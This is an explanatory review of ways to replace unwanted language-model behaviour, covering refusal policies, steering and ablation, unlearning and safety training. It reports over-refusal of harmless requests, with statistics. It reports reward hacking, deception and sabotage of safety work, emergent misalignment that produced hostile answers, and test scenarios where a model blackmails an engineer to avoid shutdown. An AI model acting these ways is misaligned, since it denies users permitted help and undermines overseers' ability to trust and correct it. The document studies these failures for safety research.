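
SEAR scored 0.930 on a measure that combines safety under attack with willingness to answer harmless requests. The same model trained only for safe answers on harmful prompts scored 0.892, and an earlier model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909. The combined score is a quadratic mean, which slightly favours uneven results. For example, scores of 1.0 and 0.8 on the two parts give 0.906, while 0.9 on both gives 0.900. SEAR was also somewhat better than the models trained with other rewards at returning to a safe answer after an attacker had started its reasoning in a harmful direction.

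On harmful prompts, this method rewards the answer only for the absence of harm, so "I can't assist with that" gets the same reward as a reply that offers alternatives. A developer could in principle score the answer by multiplying helpfulness and safety, as OpenAI does. They would also have to hide the reasoning from users, since it may contain the material that the answer withholds.

### What developers ask of their models

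Published policies prescribe different replies to different requests. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), models should respond to most restricted requests by briefly explaining why they can't answer in full and then helping as far as the rules allow. If the user has stated an illicit purpose, the model should simply refuse. If the information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions. The model should never preach when it refuses.

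These rules favour being open about withholding, because they let the user know that the answer is incomplete. The suggested wording, "Sorry, I can't help with that", uses "can't" where "won't" would be more exact, but most people probably understand it as "I'm not allowed to", so it is unlikely to mislead them.

OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on October 29, 2026, announced a reorganisation around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and does, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A silently weakened answer is hard to reconcile with that value.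 The October update also removed much of the detailed style guidance. The 2025 advice on declining was part of the style guidelines, so its wording may have changed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version similar overall, with the same absolute limits.

Anthropic has described a related approach. According to Yuan and colleagues, the company's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports that training favoured answers that both comply with policy and are more helpful. They point out that, unlike OpenAI's method, this doesn't explicitly reward indirect help.

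Models don't always follow such policies. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules, mainly using each developer's own model as the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied 84 per cent of the time on average and GPT-4.1 79 per cent, but OpenAI's models were better at avoiding judgemental refusals.

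## What do steering and ablation put in place of the activity they remove?

Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Ablation disables one part of a model so that researchers can see what the part contributes. Neither method can leave a number out, because each layer computes with all the numbers from the layer before it. Software that removes a feature has to write another number in its place, and that number is a replacement just as "fantasy" or "I don't know" is.

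### A value for the missing feature

Suppose one number in a model's activations, *a*, measures how strongly the model associates an author with crime. It is 9 for the quarter of authors who write true crime and 1 for the rest. The model answers "true crime" with probability σ(*a* − 5), where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. A researcher asks how the model would answer a question about one of the true crime writers if the model didn't have this feature.

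| Replacement | Value of the feature | Probability of "true crime" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.98 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.007 |
| Average over all authors | 3 | 0.12 |
| Value for another author | 1 or 9 | 0.02 or 0.98 |
| Best constant | 3.95 | 0.26 |

Setting the feature to zero makes the model nearly certain that the author doesn't write true crime. No real author has a value that low, so the model treats zero as even stronger evidence against crime than a romance writer's 1, rather than as missing information. Substituting another author's value either changes nothing or makes the model confidently wrong. The best constant gives a probability of 0.26, the model's average over all authors, which is a sensible answer when the only information available is how common crime writers are.

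Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the last method optimal ablation. It replaces the feature with

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

where *M*(*X*) is the original model's prediction for prompt *X*, *M*(*X*, *a*) is its prediction with the feature fixed at *a*, and the loss measures the gap between them. The table uses the KL divergence of the original prediction from the ablated one.

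Li and Janson argue that a replacement value can do harm by deleting information about the prompt and by inserting false information, which they call *spoofing*. Every constant deletes the same information, so any loss beyond that of the best constant comes from spoofing.

Researchers compared ablation methods in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11 per cent of the loss from setting the output to zero, 33 per cent of the loss from using its average, and 18 per cent of the loss from using its value on another prompt. By this account, about 89 per cent of the apparent damage from setting the output to zero came from the inserted value.

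A fourth method came much closer to optimal ablation. It takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names. But someone has to design suitable sentence pairs for each task, and the replacement value still carries some information about the original prompt.

The choice of replacement value also affects which parts of a model seem to matter. When Li and Janson kept only 1,000 connections between components and ablated the others, the loss was 62 per cent lower with optimal constants than with averages. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that replacing activity with zero was too aggressive, so the reduced model needed more components to perform well.

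A researcher who wants to measure a component's contribution should therefore avoid spoofing, but a developer who wants a model to fail at a task may want it. The first section's method of steering by fixing features for biological weapons at a negative value inserts its own signal.

### The harmless set is part of the choice

Steering usually acts on a direction in the activations rather than on a single number. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, define a steering vector as the difference between two averages:

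$$s=\mathbb{E}[h\mid C=1]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid C=0]$$

Here *h* is the activation at some layer, and *C* is 1 for prompts that have the concept and 0 for those that don't. There are two common ways to use the vector:

$$\text{add: } h+\alpha s\qquad\qquad \text{remove: } h-\langle h,s\rangle s$$

The number α sets the strength and sign of the addition. For removal, developers first scale *s* to length one. The formula then sets the value along *s* to zero, which amounts to zero ablation of a direction.

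When a steering vector is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean activation on harmless prompts, subtracting the whole vector moves the harmful mean exactly onto the harmless mean. The choice of harmless prompts therefore determines what replaces the removed activity.

Suppose two features describe each prompt, one for danger and one for asking how to do something, and harmful prompts average (3, 2). If the harmless prompts are recipe and repair questions that average (0, 2), the difference between the averages is (3, 0), which contains only danger. If they are small talk that averages (0, 0), the difference is (3, 2), which also contains the request for instructions. Removing the (3, 2) direction from a recipe request at (0, 2) gives about (−0.9, 1.4). The request has lost almost a third of its "how to" value, and its danger value has fallen from 0 to −0.9.

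Even a well-chosen direction can overlap with the direction of a feature worth keeping. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports that if the two directions have an overlap of ρ, removing the first shrinks the second to √(1 − ρ²) of its original length. An overlap of 0.6 leaves 80 per cent, and an overlap of 0.9 leaves 44 per cent.

### The smallest change to a representation

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, looks for the smallest edit that hides a concept from every linear classifier. It proves that a concept is hidden in this sense exactly when the average activation is the same for every class, such as toxic and non-toxic text. The edit is

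$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,\big(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

*W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts only the deviation from the average, so the average remains as the replacement. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that this formula reduces to the simpler removal formula when the activations already average zero and vary equally in all directions.

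LEACE minimises the mean squared distance between the old and new activations, whether that distance is Euclidean, Mahalanobis or any other that comes from an inner product. In the loan example, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance picked different nearest cases, but here a developer doesn't have to choose between them. The guarantee is limited, though, because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, a linear score can still rank examples by the concept better than chance after their averages match.

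Hiding a concept also isn't the same as avoiding it. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, warn that a model that can't distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might write more toxic text. They derive two edits that change only the toxic activations and leave the others alone. The first shifts them so that their average matches the non-toxic average. The second, called minimally modified counterfactuals (MiMiC), also matches how the activations vary. For a single feature, it is

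$$h'=\mu_{\text{non}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{non}}}{\sigma_{\text{tox}}}\,(h-\mu_{\text{tox}})$$

where μ is a group's average and σ its standard deviation. The table assumes equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. The toxic ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and the non-toxic ones average 1 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Edit | Toxic text that starts at 6 | Non-toxic text that starts at 1 |
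|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| LEACE | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Match the average | 3 | 1 |
| MiMiC | 2 | 1 |

LEACE moves the non-toxic text towards the toxic average, which is the danger Singh and colleagues describe. Their own edits do not move the non-toxic text.

Both of their edits also minimise the mean squared distance, but the first has to match only the averages, while MiMiC has to match the variation as well. If both groups follow normal distributions, MiMiC also minimises the *earth mover's distance*, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Imaging minimised a similar total when it moved probability between genres.

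Singh and colleagues tried both edits on GPT-2 large. The share of toxic continuations fell from 25 per cent to 16 per cent with matched averages and 9 per cent with MiMiC. The text also became less natural, as its perplexity under a larger model rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7 respectively. The best of the other methods reached 2 per cent, but those methods all needed extra training or gradient calculations during generation.

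### Training towards a chosen state

Training can make a new internal state permanent. RMU, for example, trains the model towards a random vector, which in Li and Janson's terms is deliberate spoofing. The later layers receive a state that ordinary text probably never produced, so their training doesn't determine which words should follow. In the tests described earlier, RMU models rarely refused, and one invented a description of the drug Vioxx.

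A method called circuit breakers specifies the replacement even less. It pushes activations on harmful text away from their original state without setting a target state. In a layer of 4,096 numbers, 4,095 independent directions are at right angles to the original state, and a state along any of them has no component along the original. Circuit breakers therefore change activations roughly as gradient ascent changes answers, by moving away from the original without specifying a replacement. Yoon and colleagues class both this kind of training and RMU as obfuscation, and describe the resulting answers as unreliable or uninformative.

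Yoon and colleagues describe LUNAR as redirecting activations for forget-set prompts towards a meaningful target, regions that express an inability to answer, so that the model declines in coherent sentences. ReVa similarly trains RMU models towards a refusal direction. Yoon and colleagues count LUNAR as refusal training because it changes whether the model answers without establishing that the knowledge has gone.

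### One formula, any displacement

Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, separate the choice of replacement from the rest of the calculation. GROM edits a weight matrix *W* in one step, without gradient training. Software records the inputs to that matrix on text to forget, *X_f*, and on text to retain, *X_r*. It then looks for an addition *P* that shifts the outputs for the first group by a chosen displacement *D* and leaves the outputs for the second group alone:

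$$\min_P\;\frac{w_r}{r}\lVert PX_r\rVert^2+\frac{w_f}{s}\lVert PX_f-D\rVert^2+\mu\lVert P\rVert^2$$

There are *r* inputs to retain and *s* to forget. The weights *w_r* and *w_f* balance the two aims, and μ penalises large edits. The exact solution is

$$P^*=\frac{w_f}{s}\,D\,X_f^{\top}A^{-1},\qquad A=\frac{w_r}{r}X_rX_r^{\top}+\frac{w_f}{s}X_fX_f^{\top}+\mu I$$

This holds for any fixed *D*, and *A* doesn't contain *D*. The data and weights determine how far the output for each input moves, and *D* determines where it goes.

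For example, suppose the input to forget is (1, 0), the input to retain is (0.6, 0.8), both weights are 1 and μ is 0.1. The output for the input to forget moves by 0.87*D*, and the output for the input to retain moves by 0.07*D*. These fractions are the same whether *D* points towards a refusal, towards a random state or away from a particular word. Because the unintended shift is also in the direction of *D*, a developer who chooses a refusal as the replacement risks pushing the model slightly towards refusal on other inputs.

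Batorski and colleagues use two displacements. The first lowers the score of the memorised next token. When they apply it to the model's final matrix, all the other scores stay the same, so the remaining answers keep their relative probabilities, as they do under conditioning. If each genre in the earlier example were one token, lowering the score of "true crime" by 5 would give "fantasy" 0.62, "detective fiction" 0.25 and "romance" 0.12. Five steps of gradient ascent gave "fantasy" 0.93.

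The TOFU experiment applied this displacement to earlier layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how far the old answers disappeared after the model had to forget 10 per cent of the dataset's fictitious authors.

| Model | Word overlap with the old answers | Probability of the old answers | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Retrained | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
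| RMU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| AltPO | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| GROM | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

GROM pushed the old answers well below the retrained model's level. This improves the scores that Batorski and colleagues use, but it overshoots if the aim is to match the retrained model, which is what TOFU's own forget quality score measures. AltPO came closer to the retrained model. Too large a displacement also lowers model utility, which fell to 0.13 when GROM was applied at about three times the chosen strength.

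The second displacement is a single random direction, as in RMU. Batorski and colleagues use it for WMDP because the answer to a multiple-choice question is only a letter, so suppressing the words of the hazardous text has little effect. Accuracy fell from 73 to 29 per cent on the biology questions and from 65 to 55 per cent on MMLU. NPO reached 27 and 51 per cent, but it took 24 minutes and GROM took 12 seconds.

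None of these scores shows what the model writes instead. The same formula could also describe a displacement towards a refusal, but Batorski and colleagues didn't try one.

### Refusing first, then offering an alternative

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) build two steering vectors to get a refusal followed by something useful, a reply that safe-completion training also aims for.

The refusal vector is the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refuses, minus the average for harmful prompts that it answers. Because both sets of prompts are harmful, much of the dangerous subject matter cancels out, which would not happen if the second set were harmless. The two sets may still differ in other ways, such as how openly the prompts state their purpose.

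The alternative vector is computed from the model's answers to the same harmful prompts under two instructions. One asks for a short refusal, a reason and a safe alternative, and the other asks for only a short refusal. The vector is the difference between the average activations under the two instructions, minus any part that lies along the refusal vector.

AltSteer adds both vectors while the model writes, with strengths that change at each token *i*:

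$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i)=\lambda_{\text{ref}}(0)\Big(1-\sqrt{i/T}\Big),\qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i)=\lambda_{\text{alt}}(0)\Big(1+\sqrt{i/T}\Big)$$

*T* is the maximum length, 512 tokens. For Llama 3.1, the refusal vector starts at 1.5 and fades to zero, while the alternative vector starts at 1.0 and doubles. The alternative vector overtakes the refusal vector after about 20 tokens. Kwon and colleagues found that the model's activations stopped pointing towards refusal around token 25, as phrases such as "However, I can" appeared.

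AltSteer steers only if the prompt's activations point towards refusal on average across all layers. An earlier method, CAST, used a threshold at one layer and often misclassified mathematics questions as harmful requests. CAST cut Llama 3.1's accuracy on school mathematics from 74.6 to 0.4 per cent, whereas AltSteer left it at 74.3 per cent.

Kwon and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge replies to 1,345 harmful prompts. The last column shows the share of all replies that offered an alternative but also included harmful information.

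| Model and steering | Safe alternative | Alternative with harmful information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, none | 22.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1, refusal vector only | 23.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1, alternative vector only | 50.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1, AltSteer | 61.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, none | 84.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, AltSteer | 83.1% | 7.2% |

On Llama 3.1, AltSteer added about 39 safe alternatives per 100 harmful prompts, and about 11 that leaked something harmful. Including the refusal vector led to fewer leaks than using the alternative vector alone, but many remained. A developer who cares most about avoiding dangerous detail might prefer SafeSwitch, a rival steering method that produced safe alternatives only 30 per cent of the time but leaked in 0.6 per cent of replies.

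The order of the two vectors also matters. With steering always on, 96 per cent of replies to one set of 100 malicious requests both refused and offered an alternative. The figure was 79 per cent when the refusal vector grew stronger over time and the alternative vector grew weaker. It was only 11 per cent when AltSteer used just the refusal vector for the first sentence and just the alternative vector after that, perhaps because many replies ended after the first sentence.

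The result also depends on how researchers word the two instructions used to create the alternative vector. With the usual steering rule and the same requests, two wordings produced a refusal with an alternative in 91 and 92 per cent of replies, and a third did so in 80 per cent. Qwen 2.5 already offered alternatives in response to most harmful requests, so AltSteer had little to add, and it slightly increased the leaks.

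## How far does the replacement spread beyond the training examples?

AltSteer altered a model's activity only when a prompt looked harmful. Training, by contrast, changes the parameters the model uses for every prompt. The replacement can spread to rewordings of the training prompts, which developers want, and to harmless requests that resemble them, which they don't. It can also spread to the model's general conduct, which can help or harm depending on what the model has learned.

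### From one wording to another

The replacement behaviour often doesn't spread to other wordings as much as developers need. In experiments described earlier, models that had unlearned one compliant wording often still complied in another, and models trained to say "I don't know" often answered the question when asked again.

Trained refusals can spread almost completely, though, even to requests the model should answer. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3, which refused very little, on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep everything else. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o also rewrote each harmless request in three ways, keeping less of the content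 each time. The table shows how often the model refused.

| Harmless test request | Before training | Trained on refusals alone | Trained on refusals and ordinary helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training request with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

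The results in the last column changed greatly with new content but hardly at all with new wording. The model had learned to refuse requests about a subject, even harmless ones, which researchers call *over-refusal*.

### Why models refuse harmless look-alikes

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. If trainers pair "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" with a refusal, the model may learn to associate refusing with "can you help me" and "create a video" as well as with the fraud. Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues *refusal triggers*. They found that the everyday questions a trained model refused were more similar to the triggers, in the model's internal activity, than the ones it answered.

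Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread with the theory of learning dynamics that Ren and Sutherland used for the squeezing effect. When one small training step teaches answer *y* to prompt *x*, the model's log-probabilities for another prompt, *x*′, change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x')\;\mathcal{K}(x',x)\;\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

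𝒢 is the slope of the loss with respect to the scores for the training prompt, and η is the step size. 𝒦 measures how much a parameter change that alters the scores for *x* also alters those for *x*′. 𝒜 converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. How far a refusal spreads from one prompt to another therefore depends heavily on 𝒦, or how similar the two prompts are to the model's parameters. Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

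Suppose, for simplicity, that 𝒦 is a single number measuring how similar a prompt is to a harmful prompt used in training. Every prompt starts with a 1 per cent chance of refusal, and training raises the log-odds of refusing the harmful prompt by 8. The log-odds of refusing any other prompt then rise by 8 times its 𝒦.

| Prompt | Similarity to the harmful prompt | Chance of refusal after training |
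|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.0 | 97% |
| Harmless look-alike | 0.8 | 86% |
| Look-alike that the model has learned to tell apart | 0.3 | 10% |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 2% |

Lu and colleagues tracked 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts during safety training. One harmful prompt was about "terminating people I don't like", and a look-alike was about how to eliminate jobs at a company. The harmful prompts and the look-alikes were highly similar at the start and stayed so, which means ordinary fine-tuning did not teach the model to separate them. The probability of a refusal reached about 10 per cent at one stage even for a question about how hurricanes form.

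To reduce over-refusal, Lu and colleagues add a stage before safety training. It pushes apart the model's middle-layer activations for harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, and keeps the later layers frozen. Safety training then follows as usual, with the same refusals. They report less over-refusal with little loss of safety or general ability. One of their tests, XSTest, is weak evidence for this because they had used its 250 harmless prompts in the new stage.

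### 248 matched examples against 22,000 ordinary ones

Trainers usually try to prevent over-refusal by mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues write the combined loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_{i}\ell(x_h^i,\,y_r^i)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{j}\ell(x_b^j,\,y_a^j)$$

The first sum covers harmful requests, *x_h*, with refusals, *y_r*. The second covers harmless requests, *x_b*, with helpful answers, *y_a*, and α sets the balance between the two sums. The harmless requests often come from a general collection such as Alpaca, which has little in common with the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues used the refusal triggers instead, so the model saw two versions of nearly the same request, a harmful one with a refusal and a harmless one with a helpful answer. The table shows results for the uncensored Llama 3.

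| Harmless training examples | Everyday questions refused | School mathematics refused | Hard look-alikes refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 from Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched examples prevented far more over-refusal, although there were about ninety times fewer of them, but they didn't eliminate it. The paper's text describes refusals as falling below the starting model's level, but in its results this didn't happen on any test with this kind of training, and happened in only a few cases with other methods.

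The Alpaca result also looks unusually bad. The model refused 96 per cent of school mathematics after training on 22,000 helpful answers, so its training was probably poorly balanced. Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and reported that it refused a little over 20 per cent of look-alikes. Comparing 248 examples with 22,000 therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of matching.

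A second comparison by Xue and colleagues is more convincing because it varies how closely the harmless examples match the harmful ones. When they replaced the matched requests with the looser rewrites, refusals of everyday questions rose from 21 per cent to 55 and 60 per cent, while the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse fell from 8.0 per cent to 3.5 and 4.2 per cent. The similarity formula predicts this kind of trade-off, because if a refusal spreads from a harmful request to its harmless look-alike, a helpful answer should also spread from the look-alike to the harmful request.

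Each of these experiments kept the harmful requests and the replacement refusals the same, and varied only the accompanying examples or the model's earlier training. A developer whose model over-refuses may therefore need better contrasting examples more than a different refusal. Damage to neighbouring image concepts has a similar cause, since it also grows with the overlap between what the model should lose and what it should keep.

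### "I don't know" and "I won't"

A model can decline because it lacks the answer or because a policy forbids it to help. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026), Son, Kim and colleagues examined whether these two kinds of refusal are separate inside a model. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set might include a request for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist and a request for the private number of a real person, each paired with a nearly identical request that the model could properly answer.

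For each of the two kinds of refusal, the researchers computed a steering vector from the refused prompts and their answerable versions. In six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Identical directions would score 1 and unrelated ones 0, so the two kinds of refusal have a good deal in common.

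A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the activations was 80 to 86 per cent accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The two kinds separated sharply only in the last layers. In those layers, the direction they shared was associated with words such as "sorry", while the difference between them separated words about available information from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first selects refusal and then the grounds for it.

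Training one kind of refusal also changed the other. The table shows the results for Llama 3 on general-knowledge questions, harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Knowledge questions answered wrongly | Knowledge questions refused | Harmful requests refused | Look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| "I don't know" only | 8.7% | 39.7% | 31.4% | 59.6% |
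| Safety only | 19.2% | 32.3% | 64.8% | 12.4% |
| "I don't know", then safety | 12.0% | 30.5% | 69.4% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then "I don't know" | 8.3% | 49.5% | 95.4% | 74.8% |
| Both mixed together | 14.2% | 47.9% | 70.8% | 16.0% |

In all three model families, teaching a model to admit ignorance made it refuse 10 to 13 percentage points more of the harmful requests. Safety training made the models refuse 15 to 30 points more of the knowledge questions. Llama gave no fewer wrong answers after safety training, so its extra refusals replaced correct answers.

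The order of training made a large difference. Models that learned "I don't know" last refused between 66 and 84 per cent of the look-alikes, compared with 15 to 32 per cent for models that had safety training last. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training broadly suppresses answers if it comes first. But their safety data were designed to discourage needless refusals as well as to teach necessary ones, so a simpler explanation is that a final round of safety training repaired the over-refusal that "I don't know" training had caused. Llama's refusal rate rose to 59.6 per cent after "I don't know" training and fell to 15.2 per cent after the safety training that followed.

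The two training sets differed in their prompts as well as their answers, so the experiment can't show whether "I don't know" would spread further than "I won't" if trainers used the same questions for both.

### Narrow bad answers with wide effects

A model can also generalise from its new answers to the sort of character that would give them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes writing that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

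Training on secure code for similar requests didn't have this effect. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the answers, and it shows that the flawed code was responsible, rather than coding practice in general. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with bad medical, financial and sporting advice, even in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

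A small amount of further training can also reverse the spread. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers largely restored a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred good answers. They traced much of the spread to internal features that resemble character types, including a "toxic persona".

These results are a warning to anyone who trains a model on false replacements, as AltPO and MEOW do. An invented birthplace is much less harmful than a hidden security flaw. MEOW's model also did no worse on a test of common misconceptions, but that test doesn't measure hostility or deceit, so it wouldn't detect this kind of change.

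### Changing the prompt and keeping the answer

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misalignment almost disappeared. Training on the same answers can therefore have different effects, depending on whether the prompts give an innocent reason for them.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training and leaves it out when the model is in use. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompts, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was removed. The method also reduced emergent misalignment.

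One proposed explanation is that an instruction asking for the trait makes it less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Using the loss from the first section, a flawed answer with a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary request has a loss of 4.61. If an instruction to write flawed code raises that probability to 0.50, the loss is only 0.69 before training starts, because the prompt already supplies much of what the model would otherwise have to learn.

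*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became deceptive and sabotaged safety work. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, this wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, although the models still cheated nearly all the time.

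Inoculation suits cases where developers can't remove bad answers from the training data. It limits how far those answers spread but doesn't supply better ones, and a prompt that resembles the training instruction may still bring the bad answers back.

### Answers that give reasons

Developers want good replacements to spread as widely as bad ones do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, studied this with tests in which a model works as an agent in a fictional organisation and can gain by misbehaving. In one test, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average.

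The researchers first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on answers in which it didn't misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers to the same scenarios with an extra instruction to think carefully about its role, be open about uncertainty and reject deception, and removed the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of answers, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the second.

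| Training answers | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasons, same scenarios | 3% |
| The same approach with about three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users, before the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice to users, rewritten to fit Claude's constitution | 1% |

The fall from 15 to 3 per cent is some of the clearest evidence that the choice of replacement matters, because the scenarios stayed the same and both sets of answers avoided the unwanted action. The filters left different numbers of examples, but repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in every set gave similar results.

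The last two rows come from conversations in which the *user* faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gives advice. A model then rewrote each answer to agree better with the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Leaving out this step raised misbehaviour from 1 to 19 per cent. This comparison again changes only the answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, since a rewrite can improve an answer in many ways.

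The advice set also matched the best result from the scenarios with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, although the prompts differed too in this comparison. Its larger benefit was in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Training on scenarios close to the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour in those audits. A developer who trains on near copies of a test may just lose the ability to detect the problem.

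Kutasov and colleagues think reasons carry over because they apply to situations that weren't in the training. A model that has only seen itself decline one sort of bait can learn just to recognise that bait. They also suspect that Claude read the test scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what AI characters do in fiction. In one sabotage test, Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, so the effect of its safety training partly depended on the name.

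To change those expectations directly, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Neither contained a prompt with an unwanted answer to replace, and the stories didn't target blackmail, but training on enough of this material still cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material rewritten as chat. The researchers guess that models are used to taking in facts from documents, whereas a chat answer full of unfamiliar claims may teach them to make things up.

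Safety training improved performance on the tests faster when the researchers added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied background instructions, without changing the users' requests. The model also improved more when they put an instruction to be ruthless before very well-behaved training answers than when they left it out. This is the reverse of inoculation. A prompt that asks for bad behaviour makes a good answer more surprising, so training has to change the model more to produce it.

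### Does good conduct usually carry over?

These successes may not be typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for another team at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) said that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already found a sign of this. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thought than when asked what they themselves thought. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model Anthropic trained with these methods.

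The evidence on documents is also mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about misaligned AI. The model became less aligned in settings close to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. Anthropic's result may differ because its later training rewarded harmlessness, which could reinforce what the model had learned from the documents. The two companies also used different documents, models and tests.

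More targeted training has had some success beyond the training examples. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for, in multi-turn audits, and on larger models. The agents could change the data and the training method at the same time, so we can't attribute the gains to the replacement answers alone.
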